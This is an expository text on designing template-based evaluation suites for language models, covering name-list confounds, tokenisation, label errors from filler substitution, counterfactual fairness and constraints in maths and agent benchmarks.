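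In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured how much a name reveals. They compared three language models with seven older tools on three sets of names: 10,000 Chinese given names in Roman letters, 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and 300 political scientists. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for the 17,998 voters who gave their race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

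| Tool | Voters labelled | Correct among those labelled | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRU (census data), surname only | 99.9 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| WRU, surname and neighbourhood | 99.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| pyethnicity (trained on voter files) | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7 | 78.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 45.1 |

Claude Haiku appears the most accurate in the middle column because it left half of the voters unlabelled, mainly White and Black ones. When pyethnicity labelled only the same number of voters, those with its highest confidence scores, it was right 94.1% of the time.

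Surnames alone are a poor guide to whether an American is Black. Using only surnames, WRU identified 16.7% of Black voters correctly and labelled 82.0% of them White. Antoniak and Mimno found the same overlap in published filler lists, where a list of "Black" surnames and a list of "White" surnames both contained Harris and Robinson. A suite that relies on such surnames would compare two nearly identical groups.

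If a model takes some fillers for the wrong group, a test will understate the model's bias. Let a and b be the average scores that a model gives to names it associates with groups A and B, and let m be the share of names on each list that it associates with the other group. If the model reacts to nothing else about the names, the measured gap is

[(1 − m)a + mb] − [(1 − m)b + ma] = (1 − 2m)(a − b).

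When the model misreads a fifth of each list, the test measures only 60% of the real gap. Pipal and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. When they grouped voters by the race a tool had assigned, the gap was 36% to 65% smaller, depending on the tool.

Keeping only the most distinctive names reduces this error but makes the list less representative of the group. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, against 50.1 for all Black voters in the sample, so a list of names that clearly signal "Black" may overrepresent younger people. With Chinese names, Haiku answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of a sample that deliberately included many ambiguous names, so keeping only the names it could classify would discard most of the sample.

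### What else a name suggests

Even a name that every reader assigns to the intended group carries other information. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, had people rate the perceived race of 1,000 American first names and 21 surnames. They also had people rate 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and these ratings varied widely even among names that signalled the same race and gender. A researcher who picks two names from each group may therefore unintentionally vary several other traits.

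Social class is the best-documented of these. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) found in five surveys, the largest with 5,631 respondents, that names which signal race also affect judgements of class. Morla and colleagues found the same problem when they checked the names in their own benchmark. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived social standing varied with race.

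Names also signal age. When Johfre tested how people perceive 228 American names, most strongly signaled age, and older-sounding names were much more likely to seem White than Black. Perceived age poorly matched the average birth year of people with the name, so birth records cannot replace a survey when an author wants to balance two lists of names by perceived age.

Research on hiring shows how much can depend on these details. In a well-known 2004 study, applicants with White-associated names received about 50% more calls from employers than comparable applicants with Black-associated names. A later study with different Black names failed to reproduce the result. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, examined whether the names might explain the failure. The blogger had 202 people each compare the social standing suggested by a Black name from the old study and one from the new, and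 the results were more striking than he had expected. He then asked another 201 people to guess the race and gender of some of the names, because readers might not have recognised the new names as Black. Without such checks, a study may find no discrimination only because its names were a weak signal.

Whether the extra information matters depends on the claim. An employer who wants to know how a screening system treats applicants called Lakisha doesn't need to control for class, since real applicants' names also signal class. But a researcher who claims that the system reacts to race itself needs names that match on other traits. The same limit applies to *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, whose applications differed only in the applicant's name.

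Stating the group openly avoids some of these problems. In a second experiment, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used 25 gender-neutral names and followed each with "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". Each name stays the same across the pronouns, so its class and frequency cannot explain a difference between them. But an applicant who states pronouns may also seem younger or more progressive, so this test measures something slightly different from one with gendered names.

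### Differences between individual names

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) measured how strongly particular names affected the scores of two classifiers. They took 1,000 real comments containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she" from each of four online sources, and replaced the pronoun with names from the Wikipedia list of controversial people. One classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and the other scored sentiment from −1 to +1.

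Let f(x) be the score for the original comment x and f(xₙ) the score after the name n replaces the pronoun. The study's main measures were:

- for each name, the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments;
- for the whole list, the average over comments of the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest.

The average range was between 0.103 and 0.118 for toxicity and between 0.360 and 0.420 for sentiment, depending on the source of the comments. Prabhakaran and colleagues concluded that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names. Part of the difference arises because the sentiment scale is twice as wide. As a share of the full scale, the ranges are 10% to 12% for toxicity and 18% to 21% for sentiment, so the sentiment model is still clearly more sensitive.

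The average effects of individual names were smaller. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names of politicians and actors raised it more than names of musicians and athletes did. Differences could be large in single sentences. For example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

Such shifts matter most when they change a decision. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the set A of comments labelled toxic before a swap with the set B labelled toxic after it, using the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The distance was between 0.10 and 0.40 across different cut-off scores. They took this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of toxic comments changed label, which is somewhat high because the distance also counts comments that become toxic. If the two sets are equal in size, a distance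 of 0.40 means that a quarter of the toxic comments lost the label and an equal number of others gained it.

These results come from names chosen for being controversial, so they don't show how the models would treat an ordinary passenger's name. The average range also depends on the length of the list, because adding a name can raise the highest score or lower the lowest but can't bring them closer together. Ranges from a list of 10 names and a list of 100 are therefore not comparable.

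### Frequency and tokenisation

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get a token of their own, and rarer ones consist of several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of "Emily", which may be one token, and "Emilee", which may become "Emi" and "lee". Two names that look equivalent to a reader can therefore reach the model as different numbers of tokens.

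Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenisers of 12 models. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all of them. Individual vocabularies ranged from 4,998 such names for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Aya. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear group association, the share with a single token in at least one model was very uneven:

| Group associated with the name | Single token in at least one model |
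|---|---|
| White | 47.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 46.4% |
| Black | 17.6% |
| Male | 49.8% |
| Female | 25.7% |
| White and male | 64.8% |
| Black and female | 12.1% |

Frequency and length explain part of why Black-associated names are less often single tokens than White-associated names. After allowing for both, the odds that a Black-associated name was a single token were still 0.42 times those of a White-associated name. In most models, comparing typical White men's names with typical Black women's names therefore also compares whole names with split ones.

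An and Rudinger tested whether the split itself makes a difference. They gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name and word, they recorded how often wrong answers containing the word misled the model when the name was in the story. With "Nichelle" in the story, for example, 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" misled it. This gave each of 686 names a profile of rates for many words. They then tried to predict from the profiles alone which of two groups a name belonged to. With a fair model, their accuracy would be about 50%.

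Accuracy in telling groups of names apart was close to 100% in almost every comparison. Black and White women's names could be told apart when all were single tokens, so race mattered even when the number of tokens was the same. Black women's names with different numbers of tokens could also be told apart, so tokenization was associated with a difference even when race and gender were the same. One exception was that single-token Asian men's and women's names could not be told apart. The pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names into tokens differently. "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in those models, so a list of names balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another.

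Nayeem and Rafiei tested newer models on 200 pairs of names. Each pair had one name that is a single token and one that is split into several, both from the same racial and gender group and matched on frequency, length and strength of association. The models' internal probabilities for adjectives such as "excellent" or "worried" differed systematically between the two kinds of name, in settings that included hiring and medicine. The study measured these probabilities partway through the models' computation, so they do not show how often a final decision would change. The results also do not prove that splitting causes the difference, because the matched names may have appeared unequally often in the training data.

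By contrast, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the number of tokens in a name was not relevant to the models' preferences. The same models preferred more popular names, as well as female-associated, older-sounding and stereotypically White ones. Any list of names therefore needs to control for popularity, while the number of tokens is easy to record and still worth checking for each model.

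### How the chosen words change a bias measurement

Antoniak and Mimno tested how the choice of word list affects bias measurements in word embeddings, which represent each word as a row of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar rows. A common bias test measures how close the words for a group are to a set of unpleasant words. They ran this test with six published lists of words for women, using the example of a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another.

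All six lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but the results for reviews of history and biography varied widely. Some lists produced no significant difference between the genres and others produced a large one, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they happened to use. The lists represent different things. One begins "woman, girl, mother, daughter, sister", while another, which begins "baker, counselor, nanny, librarians, socialite", lists roles associated with women.

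How the words are paired can also matter. One method is to find a direction in the embeddings that separates the words in pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the same words into different pairs, the clear gender direction disappeared. With pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling made the main direction stronger, so the obvious pairing is not always the most effective. Word frequency is another source of error. Antoniak and Mimno cite earlier work showing that a widely used test needs paired words of similar frequency, and that a researcher could choose words to produce a desired result.

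These experiments used embeddings trained on fairly small collections of text, so their effect sizes do not carry over to a suite that queries a large language model, but the dependence on the chosen words seems to. Young and Matthews describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different ways of signalling the same group produced only partly overlapping changes in the models' responses. The choice of signal affected both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

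### An invented example

Suppose that a company tests a model with the template "[NAME] has six years' experience in warehouse management. Rate this applicant from 0 to 100." All the numbers here are invented. The model gives an average of 80 points to applicants with common names and 74 to applicants with rare ones, whichever group the name suggests. The tester knows none of this and begins with ten names for each of two groups:

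| List and group | Common names | Rare names | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list, group A | 8 | 2 | 78.8 |
| First list, group B | 2 | 8 | 75.2 |
| Second list, group A | 5 | 5 | 77.0 |
| Second list, group B | 5 | 5 | 77.0 |

Group B scores 3.6 points lower with the first list, and the tester reports a bias against that group. The difference disappears with the second list, which has equal numbers of common and rare names in each group.

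Despite the second result, real applicants from group B will lose an average of 3.6 points in use if they have rare names as often as the first list suggests. A tester needs to report both results, because the balanced list identifies what the model reacts to and the first list, if it matches the applicants, estimates the harm to group B.

### Building and checking a list

Most of these problems become visible if the author keeps records and runs the suite more than once. A workable procedure is:

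1. Document the source. Note where each filler came from, the date and country of the source, and the rule for including or excluding entries. Antoniak and Mimno ask researchers to publish the full list, with labels that match it to each experiment, instead of leaving it in the code.
2. Record the attributes of each filler. For a name, these include its count in the source, the share of bearers in the intended group, its length, and its number of tokens in every model under test. Ratings of perceived race, class and age should come from a survey in the country where the system will run.
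3. Balance the lists on frequency, or group the fillers into frequency bands and compare within each band. If a group has too few common names to balance, keep its rare names and report the bands separately, because dropping them would remove many of the people the test is about.
4. Hold some fillers out. Developers who see a failure on certain names may correct the model for those names only. Fillers chosen at random within each group and kept from the developers show whether a correction extends further, and Garg and colleagues did this with identity terms. Nayeem and Rafiei split their pairs in half for a related reason: they settled how to measure on one half and took the measurements on the other.
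5. Run the suite again with a second list from a different source. The second list should represent the same groups and match the first on the recorded attributes. If the conclusion changes, the report should give both results and say which attributes differ.
6. Report the result for every filler. Suppose that nine of ten names in a group score the same as the comparison group and one scores 30 points lower. The group average falls by 3 points, which looks like a small bias against everyone and is in fact a large effect of one name.

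Results for each filler also give a baseline for judging the difference between groups. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several names for each group and compares the model's long answers in pairs. With ten names per group, there are 100 pairs across the groups and 90 within them. If answers for two women's names differ as much as answers for a woman's and a man's name, the test offers little evidence of a gender effect, even if one particular pair looks very different.

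## When a substitution changes the correct answer

A filler can belong on its list and still make the label wrong for a particular sentence. For example, someone who writes the template "The {DRINK} was cold" with coffee in mind might set the label to "negative", but "The beer was cold" is praise. The program that expands the template copies the label to every sentence without checking it, so the error is not marked in the finished suite. Invariance tests carry the same risk.

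### Five causes of wrong labels

| Cause | Template | Label | Filler that fits the label | Filler that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filler has two meanings | "Jonathan bought a keyboard. Isabella bought a {ANIMAL}. Who bought an animal?" | Isabella | hamster | mouse |
| The filler's meaning settles the question | "The {OCCUPATION} ate a bagel." Does it follow that the woman ate a bagel? | neutral | accountant | nun |
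| Readers know something about the person or place | "{NAME} gave a speech." Does it follow that a former president gave a speech? | neutral | Maria Lopez | Barack Obama |
| The filler has a social meaning | "That's so {IDENTITY}." | not toxic | straight | gay |
| Two fillers clash | "The {DRINK} was {TEMPERATURE}." | positive | beer with cold, tea with hot | tea with cold |

An ambiguous filler can also leave a sentence with no sensible label. A program that swaps every occurrence of the identity terms "straight" and "gay" will turn "Go straight to the gate" into "Go gay to the gate".

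The correct answer can depend on knowledge of ordinary things as well as famous people. When Ribeiro and colleagues invited the Microsoft team to test its own sentiment service, the team proposed sentences such as "There was no {AC}", which are complaints because passengers expect air conditioning. Filling the gap with "turbulence" makes the sentence positive. Changing a place name can also change the answer. "Ana moved to {CITY}" implies that Ana moved to France if the city is Lyon, but not if it is Leeds.

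Clashes between fillers are the easiest to miss. "Cold beer" and "hot tea" can each make a sentence positive, so an author who tries every filler once may approve all four words without seeing "hot beer" or "cold tea". Two lists of ten words contain 20 fillers but produce 100 combinations. A common clash occurs when two placeholders share a list. If "{NAME1} is taller than {NAME2}" draws both names from the same list of 20, 20 of the 400 sentences (5%) compare a person with themselves.

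A quick check is to read the template with the gap left blank. "I didn't love the ___" is negative whatever the missing noun is, while "There was no ___" could be positive or negative. The label is safe when the answer depends only on what all the permitted fillers have in common. The author also has to check the list for words that add information the others lack. The bagel sentence seems safe when read blank, for example, because an unspecified occupation doesn't indicate gender, but a particular occupation might.

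### Two million labels from one template

The bagel sentence comes from *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019), which uses natural language inference to test whether stereotypes in word embeddings lead to unjustified conclusions. The template puts an occupation in the first sentence and a gendered word in the second, and keeps the verb and object the same. With 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words (man and woman, guy and girl, gentleman and lady), it produces over two million cases. All are labelled "neutral" because the occupation doesn't reveal the person's gender.

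The measure of bias is how far a model departs from "neutral". Given "The driver owns a cabinet", a model built on GloVe embeddings gave a probability of 0.497 that "The man owns a cabinet" follows, and 0.654 that "The woman owns a cabinet" contradicts it. "Neutral" was the model's most probable answer in only 39.4% of cases, and the figures for ELMo and BERT embeddings were almost the same. Some of the departures from "neutral" are probably ordinary error, since a model that is poor at inference would also miss "neutral" often. The contrast between "man" and "woman" is therefore better evidence of bias than the overall percentage.

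The label "neutral" would be wrong for an occupation word that already implies a gender. If both sentences describe the same person, as is usual in this task, "The nun ate a bagel" implies that the woman ate it and contradicts the claim that the man did. Dev and colleagues therefore removed "nun", "salesman", "saleswoman" and other gendered words from their list.

If they had overlooked one such occupation, such as "nun", more than 12,000 cases would have had the wrong label. The overall score would barely have changed, because one occupation makes up only 0.6% of the suite. But in a ranking of occupations by bias, "nun" would have come first even for a model that made no mistakes, because all its answers about nuns would have been counted as biased.

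Some words are harder to judge than "nun". "Priest" implies a man in the Catholic Church but not in the Church of England, so its label depends on what the reader knows about the setting. "Nurse" is easier to label. Most nurses are women, but the word does not imply that a nurse is a woman, so "neutral" remains correct.

Later work used the same property of words deliberately. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) uses different word lists for different labels. Its neutral templates use words such as "guy" and "lady", while templates labelled "entail" or "contradict" start from words such as "father", "king" and "grandmother", which specify the person's gender. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), a neutral case introduces someone with a unisex name and a mostly male occupation, and then asks about "he". The neutral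 label is correct only if no other filler, including the verb phrase, reveals the person's gender. It would be wrong for "Taylor is a plumber, looking for his keys", because "his" reveals Taylor's gender.

A template with correct labels can still give unstable measurements. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) found in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* that rewording the bagel template changed the amount of bias it measured.

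### Names and places in CheckList

CheckList's tests swap names and places in real text, so the test writer doesn't control the rest of the sentence. One tweet asks JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba. The request makes less sense with Canada, because airlines already fly there, but the sentiment stays the same because the writer is still enthusiastic about the airline. Another tweet says "I miss the #nerdbird in San Jose", using a nickname for a flight popular with technology workers. Replacing San Jose with Denver loses the joke, but the writer still misses something.

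The expectation would be wrong if the new place made the request sound sarcastic, as "the first to fly to Chernobyl" might. The right expectation after a name change also depends on the task, as Ribeiro and colleagues note. A system that drafts replies to customers should answer the Cuba and Canada tweets differently, so a test that required the same reply would penalise a good system.

CheckList tests whether models can detect duplicate questions by replacing a name in both questions and expecting the same answer as before. In the pair "Why isn't Hillary Clinton in jail?" and "Is Hillary Clinton going to go to jail?", it replaces Clinton with the unknown Nicole Perez. The expectation is reasonable, because the wording of the two questions differs in the same way for either woman, but it is not certain. A reader who knows the politics may take both questions about Clinton as the same complaint,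 whereas for Perez one asks for a reason and the other for a forecast. BERT failed 11.8% of these tests and RoBERTa failed 9.4%, and a few of those failures may be reasonable answers.

Changing the name in only one question of a pair makes the expected label much more certain. "What does India think of Donald Trump?" cannot be a duplicate of a question about what India thinks of John Green. The expected label is wrong only if the new filler refers to the same thing as the old one, as "Türkiye" does for "Turkey". BERT failed 35.1% of such cases and RoBERTa 30.1%, and label errors can explain very little of that.

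### Asymmetric counterfactuals

Researchers have studied swaps of identity terms most closely. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) examined a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. The classifier lacks what they call counterfactual token fairness, where a counterfactual is a copy of a comment with one identity term exchanged for another.

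Let Φ(x) be the set of all counterfactuals of a comment x that a given list of identity terms can produce, and let f(x) be the toxicity score. The classifier is fair in this sense, within a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x).

To measure how far a classifier falls short, Garg and colleagues compute a gap for each comment:

gap(x) = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x).

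The gap for a dataset is the average over all comments that have counterfactuals. They published scores for "Some people are ..." with five different endings, before and after three attempts to correct the classifier:

| Classifier | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
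| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

If these five terms were the whole list, the sentence with "gay" would differ from the others by 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94 under the original classifier, and its gap would be 0.78. With logit pairing, the gap would be 0.0025.

Equal scores are right for these sentences, but not for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Internet users often use "gay" as an insult and do not use "straight" that way, so only the first remark is likely to offend. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that must score both alike will either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark.

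To avoid most asymmetric pairs, Garg and colleagues rely on comments that human raters have judged non-toxic. If a sentence is offensive with only one of 50 identity terms, all 49 swaps from the offensive version change the correct answer, but only one of the 49 swaps from any harmless version does. The researchers also expect stereotypes to appear more often in toxic comments.

The rule has exceptions. For example, replacing "black" with "white" can turn a harmless comment about "black power" into a toxic one about "white power". The rule also does not extend to tasks such as sentiment analysis, where asymmetric pairs do not necessarily occur mainly with one label.

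### What happened when the scores were made equal

Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured the gaps on short comments from another forum, of at most ten tokens. They split the 47 single-word identity terms from the earlier Wikipedia study into 35 for training and 12 to hold out, and added three two-word terms to the evaluation. They compared three corrections:

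- Blindness replaces every identity term in the list with the same marker, so the classifier cannot tell which group a comment mentions.
- Augmentation adds counterfactual copies of the training comments, each with the label of the original.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a comment and its counterfactual get different raw scores. A factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.

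| Method | Gap, non-toxic comments, training terms | Gap, non-toxic comments, held-out terms | Gap, toxic comments, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| Logit pairing on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 |

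Overall accuracy barely changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. The strongest logit pairing removed almost the entire gap for the terms used in training but only 16% of it for held-out terms. Blindness had almost no effect on terms outside its list, including "Christian", which is why that term scores 0.16 in the earlier table while the other four score 0.61. Testing only the training terms would have made the problem look solved.

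The last column is worrying because a gap between toxic comments and their counterfactuals is sometimes correct. Logit pairing removed this gap even when training applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments. The classifier had learned to treat the identity terms as near-synonyms everywhere, including in insults.

Garg and colleagues compared the original and corrected classifiers on toxic comments with identity terms. The corrected classifier missed 83 that the original had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 and none of the 20 had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the particular group mattered to the offence. This could explain about a third of the new misses, but not the rest.

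A later proposal tries to recognise asymmetric pairs automatically. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each sentence is, and keeps a counterfactual only if it is at least as probable as the original. A stereotype should become less probable when another group replaces the stereotyped one, so the filter should drop that pair. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) extends the approach by checking whether the group terms are interchangeable in each context.

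The filter works in only one direction. "That's so gay" is presumably more probable than "That's so straight", so the filter would drop the swap from the first to the second. But if the data contained "That's so straight", the swap to "That's so gay" would pass, and the test would treat different scores as an error, even though the scores should differ. The filter will also tend to discard swaps to rarely mentioned groups, for which testers most need templates, because replacing a common group term with a rare one usually makes a sentence less probable.

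### Whether equal treatment is the right expectation

The case for equal treatment starts with how a failure affects people. A forum that blocked comments with high toxicity scores would have stopped anyone from posting "Some people are gay". Comparing error rates between groups can miss this kind of fault. Garg and colleagues describe a dataset in which two identity terms never appear in the same contexts. A classifier could judge every comment in it correctly, and so be equally accurate for both groups, but still make mistakes when one term appears in a context where the classifier has seen only the other. Swapping the terms reveals this fault without anyone having to decide what the correct score is.

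Requiring equal treatment also sets the standard before the results are seen. If a company is allowed to explain each difference afterward, it can excuse almost any bias as a response to real differences between groups. When a hiring test uses identical résumés and changes only the applicant's name, the company has no legitimate difference to cite, because a name is not a qualification.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has taken colour-blindness as its model, but that in many important settings a good answer has to distinguish between groups. Compulsory military service in the United States applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong about the law. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, and a classifier that ignores the difference will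 underrate the first insult or overrate the second. Medicine has similar examples. A doctor has to consider pregnancy as a cause of abdominal pain in a woman but not in a man.

Wang and colleagues built a suite of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios to measure whether models make such distinctions when they should. After testing ten models, they concluded that this ability is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may make it worse. Garg and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With the strongest logit pairing, the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112, although the difference in the share of harmless comments passed fell from 0.084 to 0.041.

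Both sides can accept that two texts with the same correct answer should get the same output, but they disagree about which texts those are and who decides. Wang and colleagues distinguish between benchmarks based on facts, on values and on associations. The military service question rests on a fact, so its author can look up the law and give men and women different labels. The terrorist example rests on a judgement of harm that reasonable people may not share, so the suite's author has to state whose judgement the labels follow.

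A simple rule is unlikely to settle such cases. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reached this conclusion after asking people which pairs of comments a toxicity classifier should treat alike, and it warns against using their judgements to evaluate high-stakes applications. Equal treatment is still the better default for most template suites, because the author writes the whole sentence and can make sure nothing in it affects groups differently. It is a poor default when the sentence is about the group itself, or when the swap is made in real comments that nobody has read.

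### Computing the answer from the fillers

Where the correct answer is supposed to vary with the fillers, a formula can take the place of the fixed label, as in MGSM-Pro's arithmetic problems. The limits on the fillers then need as much care as the formula. Consider this template:

"A bakery makes {n} rolls and packs them all in boxes of {b}. It gives away {g} boxes and sells the rest. How many boxes does it sell?"

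The expected answer is n/b − g. Let n be 24, 30 or 36, let b be 4, 6 or 8, and let g be 2 or 5. That gives 18 combinations, of which these are five:

| Rolls (n) | Box size (b) | Given away (g) | n/b − g | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 36 | 6 | 5 | 1 | yes |
| 30 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 | no, the last box is half empty |
| 24 | 8 | 5 | −2 | no, there are only three boxes |
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 0 | no, there is no "rest" to sell |

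A program without constraints would record −2 as the correct answer to the fourth problem, and a model would fail for replying that the bakery cannot give away five boxes when it has three. To prevent this, b must divide n, and n/b must be greater than g. These conditions define the set of permitted choices, E(t) in the earlier formula. They remove nine of the 18 combinations, six because the rolls do not fill a whole number of boxes and three because too few boxes remain.

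The conditions also change how often some fillers appear. Boxes of eight appear in a third of all combinations but in only one of the nine usable ones. To get more usable combinations with boxes of eight, the author would have to add larger numbers of rolls, such as 48 or 96, which would make the arithmetic harder. An impossible problem can still be a useful test, but it needs its own template, with "this cannot happen" as the expected answer.

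### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known suite of this kind is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates and made 50 versions of each. For every template they specified the variables, the values that each may take, and conditions such as divisibility. Several checks guarded the labels:

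- A program confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template text.
- It also confirmed that the original values met the conditions and led to the original answer.
- The researchers read ten random versions of each template.
- After the tests, they reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% on the 100 original problems to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models at the time were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

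Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers, a difference that has nothing to do with memory. They measured it by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a problem. For the bakery, 24 rolls in boxes of four with two given away would score 2.3, and 96 rolls in boxes of eight with five given away would score 3.6, though the steps are the same. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in only four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect.

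Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection. They explain that many values fail the conditions, so they widened the ranges slightly to get 50 versions of each problem. They judged this harmless because the answers seldom had more than three or four digits, and models such as Gemma2-9B made almost no mistakes with numbers of that length. But they counted the digits in the answers, while Długosz and colleagues looked at the numbers in the questions. A model that is good at isolated sums may also be less accurate when the sums are part of a longer problem. Even if all the labels in GSM-Symbolic are correct, the comparison may still be unfair because the two sets differ in difficulty.

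In another part of the study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to each problem, assuming that it would not change the correct answer. Scores fell sharply, by more than 65 percentage points for one small model. The assumption clearly holds for some of these problems. If Oliver picks kiwis on three days and five of them are a bit smaller than average, he still has the same number of kiwis. Other problems are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, which ignores the donation. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" makes that reading plausible, so it is hard to call the answer a plain failure of reasoning.

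Later suites use the same method and have the same limits. *LPDS* (2026) reuses the GSM-Symbolic templates with longer lists of names and objects but the same number ranges, so any shift towards larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic carries over. TemplateGSM, which *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes, has 7,473 templates written by GPT-4 and about 7.47 million problems. One problem has numbers that work but an absurd story, in which Rosy Plascencia sells 238 air fryers to her friends in April at a yoga studio boutique in rural Kentucky.

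A program that solves each problem guarantees only that the answer follows from the formula. If GPT-4 wrote a question that does not match its formula, about a thousand problems would share the mistake. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) instead writes the mathematics first, uses a solver to confirm that a solution exists and supply the answer, and then puts the problem into words. This rules out impossible problems like the bakery's missing boxes, although the wording can still misstate the mathematics.

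### Constraints in tests of agents

When the system under test is an agent that operates software, the correct result depends on the data in the software as well as on the fillers. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built DigiWorld, a set of 15 imitation phone apps with 387 task templates and about ten user profiles per app. One template is "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". "Send $200 to Bob" is a fair task only if the account holds at least $200 and Bob is among the contacts.

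DigiWorld checks every combination of task and profile before any agent runs:

- The coherence check fills placeholders from the profile's own database, so that a reference to a room in the smart home app points to a room that exists. In the payment app, a placeholder named "safe_amount" always produces a sum below the balance.
- The feasibility check applies conditions such as a minimum balance, a minimum number of transactions, or a maximum number of saved addresses for tasks that add one.
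- The triviality check runs the scoring program on the starting state and drops the combination if the task already counts as done.

The expected result also comes from the data. A request to find the most recent transaction has a different answer for each profile, and the scoring program looks it up. This makes memorised solutions nearly useless. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a successful run of clicks and keystrokes for each task and replayed it blindly. On OSWorld, an older benchmark in which every task starts from the same state, the replay succeeded 71.1% of the time, slightly more often than the model that produced the recordings. On DigiWorld, the replay succeeded 6.9% of the time, while the model succeeded 45.7% of the time.

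As with the bakery, the constraints affect what the suite contains. Profiles with little money appear only with small transfers, so an apparent effect of the amount may be an effect of the profile. The feasibility check also removes every task in which the agent should stop and report that the account has too little money, though real users will sometimes make such requests.

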